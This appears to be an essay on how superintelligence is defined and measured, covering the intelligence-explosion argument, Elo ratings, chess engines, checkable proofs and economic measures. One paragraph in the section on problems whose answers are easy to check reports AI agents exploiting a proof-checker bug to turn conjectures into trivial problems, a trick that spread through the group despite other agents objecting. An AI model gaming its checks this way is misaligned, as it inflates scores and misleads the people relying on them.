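Suppose the organisation in Genewein and colleagues' definition has 30,000 experts. In ten years they do 300,000 years of work, which a superintelligence would have to match in one year. The fast mind does 1,000 years of thinking in a year, or about 4,400 working years because it works around the clock. That is far short of 300,000, although the mind is what Bostrom meant by a speed superintelligence. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, and Hutter's *Can intelligence explode* (2012) also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion.

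How much the fast mind achieves also depends on how much of the work is thinking. To such a mind, a one-day experiment lasts nearly three years. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can't make it more than ten times as fast.

A million copies of a model can do a million years of work in a year, which is more than enough if the work can be divided. Unlike the members of a human organisation, the copies can exactly duplicate the memory of one that has mastered a subject, and they can exchange information very quickly. But because they are alike, they may all try the same approach to a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, at least one of a million independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time, but the chance stays at one in a million if all the copies try the same thing. Genewein and colleagues leave open how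 much a group of near-identical models gains from its size.

Adding more people can't always make up for a lack of depth. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Voting is a crude way to combine talent, and most of the voters were amateurs, so the result doesn't prove that no group could have beaten him. The same doubt applies to any attempt to identify the third system, because someone who sees a brilliant proof can't know that a large enough team would never have found it.

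Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Passing would be remarkable, but it would only match one person's insight. The test would also be hard to prepare, because the model's training text would have to leave out everything later physicists wrote.

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the definitions.

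| Definition | Human-level mind, 1,000 times faster | A million copies | Insights beyond any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Only if being quicker counts as surpassing | Only if the group counts as one machine and leads in every activity | Only if it is far ahead in every activity |
| Bostrom | Yes, the speed form | Yes, the collective form, if they coordinate well | Yes, the quality form, if it isn't slow or narrow |
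| Chalmers | No | Unclear, since he sets aside speed but not numbers | Yes, if the gap is as large as ours over a mouse |
| Genewein and colleagues | Probably not | Yes, on work that can be divided | Only if it leads in virtually every domain |

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks that talk of superintelligence begins with a mistake about natural intelligence. He says people picture a single line from a small animal to a genius, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels", which makes it easy to imagine the line continuing upwards. On his website, The Technium, he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

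Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't follow that calling one system smarter than another is meaningless. A system that is ahead of another on every ability ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. It makes sense to call an adult smarter than a toddler, for example. Sound also has many components, and a sound meter combines them into one number by weighting the frequencies roughly as the human ear does. With different weights, a low rumble and a high whistle might rank in the opposite order, but a sound that is stronger at every frequency would still measure louder.

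Kelly could answer that nothing is ahead in every domain. A squirrel may remember where it buried its nuts better than any person would, so even people don't outperform squirrels at everything. That is a good reason to write "virtually all domains", as Bostrom and Genewein and colleagues do, and to count only domains that matter to people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. In a second article called *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied that such a measure at least captures something we care about, so a machine that far exceeded us on it would still matter enormously.

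Kelly's objection does hold against claims about how much smarter one system is than another. Dominance only ranks systems, so "ten times smarter than humans" has no meaning until someone chooses weights and a unit.

### An intelligence explosion without a single scale

Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument seems to need a single quantity called intelligence, but Chalmers restates it with two separate capacities, G and H:

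1. There is a capacity G such that when a system has more of it, the system's ability to create systems with G rises at least in proportion.
2. People can create a system that has more G than they have.
3. There is a capacity H that we care about, and large enough increases in G always bring an increase in H.
4. So, unless something stops these systems from using their abilities, G will rise far above the human level, and H will rise with it.

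G might be skill at programming and H skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. Suppose people have a G of 1 and build a system with a G of 1.1, which builds one with 1.21, and so on. G passes 100 in the 49th generation. If H reaches the level we have in mind only when G has increased a thousandfold, that takes 73 generations.

These steps don't mention intelligence, but they still depend on measurement, because "in proportion" makes sense only if G has a ratio scale. Chalmers admits that if the original argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive sense of who is more intelligent. Checking the first step for programming would require a scale on which "10% better at programming" meant something, and no current index provides one.

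The most serious objections are to the first step. If each generation gains half as much as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain stays below 22%, even after compounding. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives reasons to expect a similar pattern. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first. After allowing for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace grew eighteenfold. Physical resources also run short, and the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed.

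Chalmers supports the first step with the example of Alan Turing. He says a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the first step with little direct historical support.

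The better reply is that the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks by giving them more computers. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the eighteenfold increase in researchers that took chip research more than 40 years would take little more than one. More AI researchers would speed up the thinking but not the experiments that have to run in real time. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution, which is some evidence of amplification. But this estimate covers only about a year, and Thorstad's objection is to growth that continues over many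 orders of magnitude.

Some forecasts assume such growth. As Thorstad describes it, Bostrom's model has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaching infinity at 18 months. A 1960 model similarly projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Bostrom's figures require a unit of intelligence, which nobody has defined.

One could object to the second step by arguing that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, or that they can't build anything better than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the limit. Programmers have already built systems that surpass people in single abilities, such as chess engines that beat every human player. Programming ability might amplify itself, unlike chess skill, since an engine that plays superbly can't write a better engine.

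Chalmers acknowledges that it is an open question whether H rises with G. A system could become much better at programming without becoming any better at making peace. He weakens the requirement so that more G need only bring the ability to *create* systems with H. For example, programming skill may not make a system happy, but it might help the system build happy ones. The abilities of current models tend to rise together, but this doesn't settle the question, because the reason may be that developers pay to improve each one.

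Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that something would stop these systems from using their abilities. Disasters or shortages could do so, or people could decide not to continue. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on their own training in 2026 were small examples of such a decision.

### Contests between systems

Two systems can be compared without an examiner if they compete. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference d between two ratings:

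chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has about a 64% chance of winning, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. A difference of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. Players gain or lose points when their results differ from the prediction. The only inputs are the results, so the method works as well above the human level as below it. If each of ten programs beats the one before it 64% of the time, the tenth is 900 points above the first, and the formula predicts that it would win about 178 games for every one it lost.

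Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so the scale has no true zero, and a player with twice another's rating isn't twice as good. The closely related Bradley–Terry model does have a true zero. It gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player with strength 0 loses every game. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating each opponent, which corresponds to a gain of about 120 Elo points. Lewis calls this a true ratio scale of winning odds.

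The choice between these two scales affects one of Thorstad's objections. He cites a study in which computing power applied to chess and Go grew exponentially while Elo ratings rose only linearly, and he concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But the same games also show exponential growth in Bradley–Terry strength, because each gain of 100 Elo points multiplies it by about 1.78. This reply doesn't apply to weather prediction and protein folding, where the study found a similar pattern, because those measures aren't logarithms of winning odds.

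Chess results, unlike benchmark scores, have also helped to settle which curve fits. Elo ratings originally used the normal distribution, but weaker players won more often than it predicted, so chess organisations switched to the logistic curve.

Contests measure the chance of winning, which can differ greatly from how much better one side is. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so she will have a far higher "job rating" than Bob. An employer who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random, so their ratings will be close, even though Alice and Bob are just as productive as before. For the same reason, a model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

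### Chess engines and the end of useful games

Chess has had superhuman players for longer than almost any other intellectual activity, and it shows how contests can stop working as a measure of ability. The best engines don't lose to people. If one player never scores a point against another, the rating formula can't assign a finite gap between them. A chain of weaker engines, starting with ones that people sometimes beat, can connect people to the best engines, but then the size of the gap depends on games between engines.

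Lewis doubts that such a gap measures how much better the engines are at chess. They find moves that no person would, but they win mainly because whoever makes a clear mistake in a high-level game loses, and people eventually make one. Avoiding mistakes is part of being good at chess, but perhaps it shouldn't count for nearly everything.

The engines also rarely make clear mistakes against each other, so most of their games are draws. If the stronger of two engines wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51%, because a draw counts as half a win. That puts it only 7 Elo points ahead. To separate the engines, tournament organisers start games from positions in which one side has an advantage, and each engine plays both sides. If the stronger engine wins from the better side and draws from the worse, it scores 75%, which corresponds to a gap of about 190 Elo points.

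The organisers have therefore turned a 7-point gap into a 190-point gap by choosing the positions. Lewis asks whether these tournaments measure another part of chess ability or skill at a different game, since neither engine would have reached such positions in normal play. If normal chess is a draw with perfect play, two engines of different ability could both be good enough never to lose, and no number of normal games would show which was stronger.

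### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A person looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order has to try 23 of them before reaching 83, but can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. A tester can make the problem harder indefinitely by using longer numbers. Another method is to write a short program, show its output and ask for the program. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, and the tester knows the answer from the start. Genewein and colleagues mention SuperARC, a test that similarly generates puzzles at chosen levels of complexity. Such tests need no expert, but they measure a narrow kind of skill, and brute computing power helps with many of them.

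Mathematical proofs offer a broader test, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof that people might need years to follow. In 2026, AI systems proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues also list a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve.

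Long-open problems are the closest available thing to Genewein and colleagues' test because they allow a rough comparison with humans. If many experts worked on a problem for decades and a machine solved it in days, the machine has outdone a large group at something. But nobody recorded how many years of work went into each problem, and a famous conjecture may have stayed open because the right idea was unfashionable. We also can't calculate a success rate unless developers publish their failures. The most important limitation is that solving a problem shows only a system's minimum ability, not whether it could barely manage the proof or could have done something far harder.

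Automatic checking works only if the checker is sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents ran into difficulties, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. More capable systems are more likely to find such bugs, and their scores would then rise without any improvement in their mathematics.

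For work that a program can't check, AI systems could write the tests. In one of the designs Genewein and colleagues list, an AI searches for the smallest set of tasks that best distinguishes other AIs from one another. This produces questions beyond what people could write, but it would never reveal a weakness that all the systems share. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to measure general intelligence above the human level, as opposed to performance on isolated tasks.

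### Economic results

The economic measures that Lewis prefers are attractive partly because markets produce the figures without anyone setting a test. But customers may value an improvement out of proportion to the ability it adds. The best footballers may earn a hundred times as much as ordinary professionals without running even ten times as fast, because the winners of a tournament take most of the money. Subsidised prices can also raise revenue, and employment may hardly change while companies are still learning to use a system.

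Genewein and colleagues suggest measuring AI's effect by how much ordinary economic growth it fits into a shorter time, such as a century's growth in a decade. At 2% a year, an economy grows about 7.2-fold in a century. Doing that in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year. Such growth would be strong evidence of superhuman systems, but the lack of it would prove little, since laws or a shortage of factories could hold the economy back.

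### Whether the scale has a top

Many tasks have a best possible result. A careful child can always avoid losing at noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence can't beat that child. Chess presumably has such a limit too, but Genewein and colleagues don't expect even a superintelligence to manage the computation needed to find it by exhaustive search.

The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, writes that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine could compute. Genewein and colleagues add more specific limits, such as the speed of light and the energy that computing requires. These limits give little guidance about particular abilities. For example, a problem that can't be solved exactly in a reasonable time may still have approximate solutions that are nearly as good,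 and often the only way to learn how good they can be is to find them.

AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence scale. Known brute-force methods for approaching that score need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains, so the maximum doesn't show how close a real system could get. Chalmers's mouse comparison assumes there is plenty of room above human intelligence. That is likely, given how many narrow tasks machines already do better than people, but no measurement shows how much room there is.

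Fox also addresses the more basic question of whether anyone can decide if a machine is intelligent from its complete program. Earlier researchers had used Rice's theorem to argue that this is impossible. The theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's outputs share a given property. Fox finds that it doesn't apply to machines' traits in general, so deciding whether a machine is intelligent may be possible in principle, though this finding doesn't provide a practical test.

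### Stating the distance

Limiting how far AI may exceed people requires judging when the gap is too large, but nobody has a unit for measuring that gap in general intelligence.

Performance above the human level on a single task can be measured in several ways. One is time, as when a system does in an hour what takes a team a month. Another is the number of experts needed to match the system, which is the idea behind Genewein and colleagues' definition. The second measure fails for a system with insights beyond any group, since no number of experts would be enough. Both measures also depend on who the experts are and what tools they have.

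The handicap used in games is a third unit. Go players have long given the weaker player extra stones to make a game fair, and chess engines have beaten grandmasters even when starting without a knight. The handicap at which people win half the games measures the gap between them and the engine in stones or pieces, and a tester can find it by experiment. This measure also stops working once an engine wins despite every handicap that leaves the game recognisable.
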